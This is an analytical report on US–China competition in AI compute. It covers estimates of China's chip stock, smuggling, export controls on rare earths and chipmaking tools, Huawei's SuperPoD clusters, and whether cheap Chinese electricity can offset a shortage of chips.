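American developers face growing public hostility. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

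A developer blocked by a local ban can usually look for another site. Epoch AI's list of large AI sites includes 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa, so the industry isn't tied to any one state. Local bans are therefore more likely to delay and move data centres than to reduce total construction much in the next year or two. They could have a larger effect later, because few places have spare grid capacity or a gas pipeline with room for a new power plant, and each ban rules one out. Statewide limits in Texas or Virginia would harm the industry more than dozens of local bans.

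Chinese developers seldom face organised opposition of this kind. Local governments compete for data centres, and Ulanqab's government held a signing ceremony with VNET as land clearing began.

### Counting China's compute by source

No public register lists the AI chips in China. The most complete independent count is ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate, which adds up the chips Chinese companies could have obtained by each route, mostly up to the end of 2025.

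| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 million to 4.8 million** |

Legal imports are the most certain part, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. About half of the legally imported compute comes from the H20, another quarter from about 116,000 H800s, and most of the rest from the older A100 and A800.

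For smuggling in 2024, ChinaTalk used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. For 2025 it ran a simulation that drew thousands of possible values for each uncertain input, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. That number is fragile, because a single criminal case raised it from 240,000. Prosecutors alleged in that case that executives at the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

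Epoch AI has a higher estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so the low end of ChinaTalk's range now looks too low.

Huawei supplied over three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips, with about 600,000 of its 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910C chips. Alibaba's T-Head came next with 70,500 H100 equivalents, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. A 910B uses one logic die and a 910C uses two, so Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC had made almost three million for it before that supply ended. SMIC made some of the dies, but much of this compute came from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory that China can no longer buy.

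Compute rented abroad is the largest and least certain source of China's computing power. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known clusters, especially the one Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. It argued that distance would prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs. A reader objected that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. That seems right, because the chips in a training run need fast links to one another, but their owner can be on another continent. The American rule of November 2026 could shrink this source, and the US government could cut off rented chips much more easily than chips already inside China.

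A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two estimates were made independently, but the demand estimate involved even more guessing, and either could easily have been a million higher or lower. ChinaTalk claims only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

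The estimate includes chips that have since failed, but it leaves out chips from the smallest Chinese designers and orders that Washington or Beijing hadn't yet approved. It also understates how many users China can serve, because H100e barely reflects the H20's strength at inference. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* warns that a single total is an incomplete measure of computing power.

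### The official figure and the 2030 target

China's official total for AI compute was 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to a speech on the National Data Administration's website. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an H100 chip reaches 0.99 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. If officials counted at that precision, as they have before, the total equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

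ChinaTalk's much higher figure includes chips rented in other countries. Without them it falls to 1.8 million H100e, and excluding smuggled chips as well lowers it to 1.4 million. The official total lies between these two numbers, which is reassuring because ChinaTalk and Chinese officials must have collected their data very differently. Officials may have unknowingly counted some smuggled chips, since a data centre reporting its capacity has no reason to say how it got its chips.

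The growth in the official series is harder to accept. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), the government reported 788 exaFLOPS (788,000 petaFLOPS) at 16-bit precision in June 2025. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year, but the later official figure is 1,590. A real increase of that size would have required about 800,000 H100e in six months, and Huawei's output for all of 2025 was at most 640,000. The government may have started counting more data centres. It may also have switched to 8-bit precision, which would double the total without any new chips. If it did switch, China's official stock would be only 0.8 million H100e, but this is a guess.

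China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has set a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030. At 16-bit precision, that is 9.9 million H100e, about six times the official total for 2025. Reaching it would require growth of roughly 44% a year. Nvidia is expected to produce more than twice the target amount of compute in 2026 alone.

Chinese chipmakers may still struggle to meet the target. Operators would have to add about 8 million H100e in five years, and Huawei is on course to make 0.9 million in 2026 and perhaps not much more in each of the following two years. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million in 2030 alone, which would be more than enough. Meeting the target therefore depends on Chinese memory production expanding very quickly towards the end of the decade, or on Beijing letting in many more Nvidia chips.

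### America's share of the world's compute

Estimates of the American share are fairly close to one another, at 70% to 75%, although researchers have measured different things.

| What researchers counted | United States | China | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Most clusters, especially Chinese ones |
| Chips by final country, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Chips rented across borders, and some smuggled ones |
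| Chips owned by five American companies, end of 2025 | 71% | Not given | Where the chips are and who uses them |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that an early version of the database, with over 500 systems, captured only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. A sample that small could be very inaccurate if companies in one country publicise their clusters more than those in another. Chinese companies have reasons to keep quiet about restricted chips, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

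Epoch AI's data combines customs records of chip imports with domestic production. A Chinese share of 10 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. The American share would be about 14 million, seven times as much.

Epoch AI's third count covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose share of the world's compute has risen since early 2024, when it was 63%. The same chip can be assigned to different countries depending on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. For example, Oracle, an American company, owns chips in Johor, Malaysia, that are used by Chinese customers.

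Counts of data centres and their electricity use are poor guides to AI computing power. Al Jazeera cites Stanford University's figures of 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's estimate that they used 45% and 25% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024. These figures would mean that the average Chinese data centre uses about seven times as much electricity as the average American one, so the Chinese count probably misses most of the smaller ones. The electricity figures cover every kind of computing, from bank records to video streaming, which is why they show an American lead of less than two to one.

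These shares date quickly because the compute in newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world total would reach 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, while production estimates for American designers imply about 65 million. If Huawei sold what Epoch AI expects and smuggling continued at about the same pace, China would have 3 million to 3.5 million H100e inside its borders, or 5% to 7% of the world total. The United States would have 36 million to 47 million if its share held at 72%. If Epoch AI's 10% estimate for China, published in October, already covers much of 2026, China's share has fallen less than these figures suggest.

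## Materials and equipment each country needs from the other

American and allied companies build AI chips with machines that contain Chinese magnets, and American data centres use batteries and optical fibre made partly from Chinese materials. China's power system needs little from abroad, but its data centres need AI chips, and its chip factories rely on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Since 2023 both governments have restricted some of these exports, then suspended some of the restrictions.

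### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Their most important use is in strong permanent magnets, which usually include a little dysprosium or terbium so that they keep their strength when hot. Chipmaking machines, electric cars, missiles and industrial robots all need these magnets.

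A magnet shortage would affect AI slowly. Data centres already running would be largely unaffected. Toolmakers would deliver fewer machines, which would reduce chip output a year or two later, since a new fab takes about that long to equip. Car factories, which use far more magnets and hold small stocks, would stop much sooner. China's leverage over American AI policy therefore comes mainly from the damage it could do to other industries.

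Replacing China's rare-earth supply would take most of a decade. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop. New mines also need customers, and most of the magnet makers that buy rare earths are in China. Despite years of Western efforts to diversify, China has provided about 90% of the growth in the world's rare-earth supply since 2020.

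### Gallium and germanium

China produced about 99% of the world's raw gallium in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, and controls about 79% of germanium production, according to Rhodium Group. Gallium goes into the lasers that send data through optical cables and into some of the chips that convert power for servers. Germanium goes into the core of optical fibre. A rack of GPUs can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack, so a germanium shortage could delay new data centres.

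Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium refining, and germanium is largely a by-product of zinc refining. Refineries can add equipment to recover them without a new mine, so replacing Chinese supply might take two to four years. The main obstacle is commercial, because the markets are tiny and a new producer could go bankrupt if China resumed exports and the price fell. Rhodium Group suggests that governments set minimum prices and that hyperscalers commit to buying in advance from the small existing network of producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium.

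### Batteries, transformers and inverters

The International Energy Agency estimates that China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Data centres use batteries for backup and to draw less power from the grid at peak hours. South Korean companies are the main alternative suppliers and already have factories in the United States. A new factory takes two or three years to build and needs a supply of graphite. China has accounted for about 90% of the growth in graphite supply since 2020.

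Electrical transformers give China less leverage. The United States imports most of its large transformers, but mainly from Mexico, South Korea and other friendly countries. Rhodium Group expects Japanese and South Korean manufacturers to expand. American buyers already wait three to four years, and a Chinese export ban could still lengthen that wait if China's other customers turned to the South Korean factories that supply the United States.

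Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, shipped more than half of the world's solar inverters in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie. American and European companies also make them, so replacing Chinese supply for new projects might take only a year or two. Installed inverters are a bigger worry, because many connect to the internet and a manufacturer could in principle switch off large numbers at once. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* mentions several discoveries of "kill switch" capabilities in American infrastructure more generally. US officials attributed them to China, which denied responsibility.

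### What Beijing has restricted

China's controls now resemble American ones in having licences, bans on particular users and rules that reach into other countries.

| Announced | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences to export gallium and germanium to any country | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
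| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, some battery and graphite materials, and foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2026 | Export limits on 23 AI technologies | Draft, with registration of some transfers already compulsory |

China's December 2024 ban on exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States followed new American limits on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The official wording, given in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), was that China would not permit the exports "in principle". The separate ban on exports to military users has stayed in force during the suspension, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use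 item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), notes that general licensing also continues. American buyers of gallium therefore still need Chinese government approval.

The October 2025 controls would go furthest. Companies in any country would need a Chinese licence to export a magnet, or a product containing one, if as little as 0.1% of it was Chinese dysprosium or terbium. For example, a Japanese magnet maker using Chinese terbium would need Beijing's permission to supply a Dutch toolmaker. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce this widely, but thinks the threat of enforcing it against selected companies might be enough.

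China's draft export controls of October 2026 protect Chinese know-how and would take little away from American AI companies. The draft adds 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 are in AI. The prohibited AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The restricted ones include methods for designing AI chips with dies side by side on an interposer or stacked, as in Huawei's LogicFolding.

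China's draft AI export rules cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so DeepSeek's published models would stay available. Chinese companies running their own computing centres overseas would get simpler licences.

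The draft's 12 solar technologies may matter more to the United States. They include equipment and methods for making polysilicon, wafers and solar cells. China's suspended controls of October 2025 also cover rare-earth processing equipment and battery technology. By withholding production equipment and technology as well as the products themselves, China can slow the construction of rival factories and keep its leverage longer.

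### What Chinese chip factories need

Foreign companies supply about three-quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, according to Rhodium Group. SMIC depends most on ASML's immersion DUV machines, because no Chinese company has shown a comparable one in volume production. Etching and deposition tools, which carve patterns into the wafer and add thin films to it, are easier to replace. The Chinese company Naura makes nearly every type of tool except lithography machines, and by the end of 2025 it was selling more in China than either Tokyo Electron or the American company KLA.

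From mid-2024 to early 2026, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by 36% a year. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese suppliers would sell as much as foreign ones around the end of 2029, though they would almost certainly take longer to catch up in lithography.

The lithography, deposition and etching machines that China already owns also need foreign parts and engineers, without which they would gradually lose accuracy and eventually fail. A servicing ban would therefore reduce existing production, whereas a ban on new machines only limits expansion.

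Chip design software is another weak point for China, because the three main suppliers are American or German-owned. Without access to these suppliers, Chinese companies could keep using the copies they have, but they would miss updates for new manufacturing processes. Epoch AI lists better design software among the advances Huawei needs to reach its 2031 target for stacked chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce AI chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, and that about 380,000 of those (43%) will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory. The stockpile should run out this year, so Huawei will have to switch to Chinese memory for most of that output or produce less.

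### The stacking machines China can still buy

American export controls do not cover some of the machines that Huawei most needs for its long-term plan. Epoch AI checked whether the controls cover the tools used in each step of die stacking. The table shows the main steps.

| Step | Main suppliers | Export-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Etch deep vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
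| Line the holes and fill them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grind the wafers thin | Disco, Accretech | Few restrictions |
| Bond two whole wafers together | EV Group | No |
| Bond tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Check alignment and look for defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The export controls don't cover hybrid bonders, the machines used in the two bonding steps, so Huawei can buy what it needs for its first two-layer chips. Chips with three or more layers would depend more on the controlled tools for making vertical connections.

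Besi, a Dutch company, leads the market for machines that bond individual dies. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, and Besi's hybrid bonder orders more than doubled in early 2026. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal because Besi also sells other machines in China. EV Group, whose machines matter most for LogicFolding, publishes no accounts.

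The United States could add hybrid bonders to its export controls, but it would need Dutch cooperation to cover Besi and Austrian cooperation to cover EV Group. The longer it waits, the more bonders Chinese companies can stockpile. The Chinese company Naura showed its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

### Why leverage wears out

Suppose a country stops exporting something that another country needs. The damage is roughly

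**damage = c × (T − S)**

where c is the cost of each month without the input, T is the number of months needed to replace it, and S is the number of months that existing stocks will last. Threatening to cut off supply can win concessions as long as the expected damage is large. Once the other side believes the threat, however, it buys stocks and pays for alternatives, so S rises and T falls. Carrying out the threat speeds this up, because customers then know that they can't rely on the supplier.

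China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) postponed the worst of the shortage for well over a year, while the Chinese memory maker CXMT began to produce its own. The export controls have still hurt China a great deal, because CXMT needs several more years to make enough HBM.

Leverage also depends on how much the supplier loses by withholding sales. China earns so little from germanium that an export ban costs it almost nothing in lost sales. ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Allies would therefore bear most of the cost of tighter American tool controls, which helps to explain why the Dutch government opposes them.

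### The dispute and truce of 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most countries, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, and was slow to grant them. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped a Chicago car factory for a week. The US government responded in late May by halting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that ban in early July as part of a deal for faster rare-earth licences, and later that month it allowed sales of H20 chips to China again.

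A similar second round began in late September, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China announced its broadest rare-earth controls in October, and Trump threatened further tariffs. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, each government suspended its new rule for a year.

Both sides won some concessions with their threats, but neither had enough leverage to make the other give up the controls it cared about most. Washington withdrew recent measures but kept its older controls on EUV machines, HBM and the most advanced chips. Beijing kept its licence requirements for gallium, germanium and the first seven rare earths it restricted.

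The truce has become less secure in 2026. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October controls by only two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington also formalised the extension (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Ten days later the new American rule on chips rented abroad took effect. China nevertheless extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban on 24 November. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity (Alaska Native News). The threat of a mineral cut-off evidently hasn't stopped Washington from adding restrictions.

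China's restrictions on rare-earth exports have sped up the shift to other suppliers, though from a low base. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan's experience suggests the shift can be slow. After China held up shipments in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer, but it took about a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90% to 60%.

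The MATCH Act would be a much larger use of American leverage. On 8 December the House and Senate both included it in their drafts of the annual defence bill (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*). Allies would have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Companies would need a licence to service machines in Chinese-owned fabs. Foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

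Supporters can argue that American leverage over ordinary chipmaking tools will be much weaker by 2030, so Congress should use it while China still buys most of its equipment abroad. The bill would also affect existing production, which earlier controls largely spared. But it would give every Chinese fab a reason to replace foreign tools, even ones it still prefers. ASML has warned Dutch members of parliament that the bill could backfire and provoke retaliation. Rhodium Group thinks China could restrict magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which toolmakers need.

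The timing favours China at first. If the bill became law at the end of December and the 150 days began then, allies would have until late May 2027 to comply. China could respond on 10 January by letting its suspension lapse.

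## Can abundant power make up for scarce chips?

China has enough power to run weak, inefficient chips, but it has too few chips, and more power doesn't fix that. In the United States, better chips ease the power shortage because each generation does more calculation per watt. American companies can therefore make up for scarce power with better chips much more easily than Chinese companies can make up for scarce chips with more power. China's advantage in power is far from offsetting America's advantage in chips today. It could come close around 2030, but only if Chinese memory production grew very fast while America's power supply for AI grew very slowly.

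### The claim and its supporters

The claim that the advantages balance depends on four premises:

- The United States has more AI chips than it can power.
- China has more power than it has chips to use.
- Each country can use what it has in abundance to make up for what it lacks.
- The two shortages will ease at similar speeds.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the fullest case that power can offset a lack of chips. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," he said, adding that abundant chips likewise make up for energy. He asked why Chinese companies couldn't simply link four or ten times as many chips, saying their energy was practically free and they had fully powered data centres standing empty.

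Huang's position has shifted. In November 2025 he said China was "going to win the AI race", then issued a statement putting China "nanoseconds behind America" (Nolan, 2025). A month later he described Nvidia as "generations ahead" in chips (Fortune, 2025). Nolan notes that Huang may have a vested interest, and Nvidia would gain from selling more chips to China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, objects that Huang wants to claim both that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China can manage with more of its own.

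In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI compute and would eventually solve its chip problem, investingLive reported. The same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he warned that the United States could soon make more chips than it could switch on (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*, 2026). By July he was more cautious, giving China a "good chance" of leading the world in AI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

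OpenAI makes a narrower argument that concerns only American power. In a public statement, it warned of an "electron gap", saying that China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW. In a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) asked for a national target of adding 100 GW a year. If that means nameplate capacity, the target is less ambitious than it sounds, because American developers already planned to add 86 GW in 2026, including batteries. The new plants would produce only about 18 GW on average.

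Epoch AI and Chris McGuire reject, for different reasons, the claim that abundant power can make up for scarce chips. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) calls the American power shortage overstated. McGuire accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity, data, talent and algorithms, but thinks China's shortage of chips outweighs all of them.

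### What extra power can replace

China runs out of good chips before it runs out of data centre sites with power, so more power helps only if it lets China get more work out of each chip or keep old chips in use.

Abundant power can partly make up for scarce chips in two ways, but the gains are limited. An operator with cheap electricity can keep an inefficient chip running for years after an American company would have replaced it. A chip designer can also raise the clock speed, but power use then rises much faster than performance. Huawei's folded phone processor gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Huawei reports that the design can provide either 13% more speed or 41% less power, so choosing speed takes about 70% more power for 13% more work.

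The empty data centres Huang described point to the same shortage. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) repeats an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle. Even if the true figure is much lower, a powered building without servers shows that its owner lacks suitable chips or customers, and more electricity wouldn't solve either problem.

American companies can do the opposite and use more efficient chips to make up for scarce power. If Nvidia's efficiency claims hold up, replacing Blackwell chips with Rubin will get them several times as much compute from the same power supply. A Chinese company with spare power can add compute only by obtaining more chips.

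### Huawei's large clusters

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting large numbers of them. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said that only "super nodes and clusters" could overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). A super node is a group of chips that share a very fast network, so software can treat them almost as one machine.

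The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical links between its racks. Any chip can send data to any other at 400 gigabytes a second, even when all are sending at once. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each chip can send data at 900 gigabytes a second, but only to the other chips in its 72-chip rack. Between racks, the rate falls to about 100 gigabytes a second.

The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 Ascend 950DTs and is due in the last quarter of 2026. It fills about 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres, and does up to 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). That is about 4,000 H100e. Huawei plans a 15,488-chip successor for late 2027.

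These clusters use a lot of power. Huawei's specification lists 64 chips and a 100-kilowatt supply for each computing cabinet, or 1.56 kilowatts per chip. A full SuperPoD has 128 computing cabinets, which would need 12.8 megawatts, excluding cooling and any separate network cabinets. At Abilene, 22 racks of Blackwell chips provide the same compute with about 3.3 megawatts, roughly a quarter as much.

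China can easily supply the 13 MW that a SuperPoD needs, but Huawei can't make many SuperPoDs. If all 320,000 of the 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 went into them, there would be 39 SuperPoDs, which together would have about a sixth of the compute at Abilene. Even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, McGuire expects it to make about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 of its rack-sized systems.

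### What the clusters lose

Huawei's SuperPoD has 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every pair a full-speed connection. The chips are instead arranged in a hierarchy, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. Huawei advertises a link speed of about a trillion bytes a second in each direction for each chip. Epoch AI points out that this is how fast a chip can put data into the network, and that data going to a distant chip may be delayed at a bottleneck.

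Narrow links between chips are a bigger problem for some models than for others. Many recent models are divided into "experts", each of which handles only some of the tokens. When the experts are spread over thousands of chips, each chip holds less of the model and has more memory bandwidth for its share. The messages between experts are small, so narrow links do less harm. Training involves larger exchanges of data, so the software has to keep most of them between neighbouring chips.

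Google's experience suggests that Huawei's approach can work. Google links up to 9,216 TPUs in a pod, where communication also depends on a chip's position, and it relies on these pods for its own AI. But Google has spent years fitting its software and chips to each other. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well distant parts of a SuperPoD communicate.

Reliability gets worse as the number of parts grows. Suppose each chip, with its links, fails once in five years on average. A group of 1,584 Blackwell chips would then have a failure about every 28 hours, while a SuperPoD with the same compute would have one every five hours. After a failure, a training run may have to restart from its last saved state and repeat the work done since. Huawei has built in spare optical paths and automatic recovery, which should prevent some stoppages, but optical modules fail more often than copper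 cables. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks.

Software causes further losses. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the 910C is rated at 76% of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers but reached about 60% in DeepSeek's tests. The losses can be much larger. SemiAnalysis tested two programs for running models on identical Nvidia racks and measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one and 9,228 with the other. A few good engineers could therefore improve Huawei's performance more than a new generation of chips would, and the company has open-sourced much of its CANN software so that outsiders can help.

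Huawei's software may already be improving. DeepSeek couldn't complete its R2 training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but JPMorganChase says DeepSeek reportedly trained its later V4 model on Huawei chips. If so, Chinese developers can now train a strong model on Ascends, though probably at a higher cost than on Nvidia's chips.

### Matching Nvidia's output

The 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 should equal 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 0.59 H100e per chip. At that rate, matching Nvidia's 23 million H100e would take about 39 million Ascends, 26 times Huawei's expected output. The table compares what 39 million Ascends would require with what China has. The requirements are based on 96 gigabytes of HBM per chip and 25 good chips per wafer.

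| | Needed for 39 million Ascends | Available in China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the computing equipment, at 1.5 kW per chip | 59 GW | About 200 GW spare on a windless winter evening |
| Power including cooling and losses | 80 to 105 GW | The same 200 GW |
| Advanced logic wafers | 130,000 a month | About 60,000 a month at SMIC, shared with phones and other AI chips |
| HBM | 3.7 billion gigabytes | About 23 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM for Huawei, plus its foreign stockpile |

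Power is the only item on the list that China could supply in full. Even at the higher figure, the chips would use about half of the grid's spare capacity on an evening when supply is tight, though China would have to find a similar amount for the next year's chips. Its supply of logic wafers is less than half of what it would need.

The shortfall in memory is far larger. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at the B300's 288 gigabytes each, contain about 1.7 billion gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI assumes this is 52% of the world's supply, which implies a world total of about 3.3 billion gigabytes. Matching Nvidia with Ascends would therefore take more HBM than the whole world produces. Huawei could use phone-type memory in some of the chips, as it does in the 950PR, but not in those meant for generating answers.

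Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000. Huang also said that 7 nm chips "are essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. But McGuire notes that Nvidia's last 7 nm chip was the A100, released in 2020, and Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the H100's arithmetic speed.

McGuire reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, calculating that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would give it less than half of Nvidia's compute. A hundred times McGuire's median estimate of Huawei's 2025 production is 40 million chips. That is about what Huawei would need to match Nvidia in 2026, but Nvidia's output should roughly double between 2026 and 2027.

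### What cheap electricity saves

Rabobank estimates that power makes up 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning and running a data centre, so halving the price of electricity would save 5% to 8% of that total. The share may be even lower. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW American site costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of its chips spread over their working lives. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for about $590 million of that, or 7%.

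That saving is small compared with the difference in the chips' performance. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. The B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations, or 3.4 times as many per dollar. This comparison favours Nvidia, because the B300 gains more than the Ascend from switching to 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 does about 2.3 times as many operations per dollar.

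The next table uses the smaller gap and assumes the chips run continuously for five years. The B300's electricity use is based on figures for Abilene, and the 950DT's on figures for the Huawei chips planned for Inner Mongolia. Buildings and networks would add to all three totals.

| Five-year cost per H100e | B300 in the US, 9 cents per kWh | 950DT in China, 3 cents | 950DT with free power |
|---|---|---|---|
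| Chip | $17,400 | $39,600 | $39,600 |
| Electricity | $4,600 | $6,200 | $0 |
| Total | $22,000 | $45,800 | $39,600 |

Even paying a third of the American price for electricity, the Chinese operator has the larger bill, because its chips use about four times as much power for the same arithmetic. Even if "Power is free" in China, as Gizmodo reports Huang told the Financial Times, the Ascends alone would cost 1.8 times as much as the American chips and their electricity together. Huawei has also raised the 950DT's price by 60%, so $20,000 may be too low.

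China compares much better when memory bandwidth is the limit. The B300 moves 8 trillion bytes a second for $40,000 and the 950DT moves 4 trillion for $20,000, so they offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Over five years, each trillion bytes a second would cost about $6,500 with the B300 in the United States and $5,800 with the 950DT in inland China. Cheap power could therefore give a Chinese operator a cost advantage of around 10% in generating answers for users.

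The 950DT's advantage in bandwidth per dollar may not last. Rubin has 2.75 times the B300's bandwidth, so it will offer more per dollar than the 950DT unless it costs over $110,000. Nvidia's better software also helps its customers get closer to the rated figures. Even if Huawei's chips are good value, their supply is small. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's 2026 output is about 5% of Nvidia's, slightly more than when measured by arithmetic.

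### Three dates and three measures

A country can be ahead in how much compute it has, how much it adds each year, or how much it could still add if it lost its foreign suppliers. The table gives rough estimates of all three, in millions of H100e.

The estimates for the United States assume that power is the limiting factor. The lower ones use BloombergNEF's forecast of 6 GW of new data centres a year after 2026, which already looks too low, and the higher ones hold growth at the 21 GW expected in 2026. Both assume that the new sites hold only AI chips, which somewhat overstates US computing power, and that power use per H100e starts at 1.1 kilowatts and falls at the recent rate. The estimates for China in 2028 allow for chip designers other than Huawei, chips without HBM and some imports. Those for 2030 use Epoch AI's calculations for Huawei, which assume that Chinese memory makers expand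 as planned or faster. None of the estimates subtracts worn-out chips.

| Millions of H100e | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in the United States at year-end | 33 | 51 to 97 | 87 to 223 |
| In China at year-end | 3 to 3.5 | 5 to 9 | 16 to 34 |
| Added in the United States that year | 19 | 11 to 37 | 21 to 73 |
| Added in China that year | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 8 to 18 |
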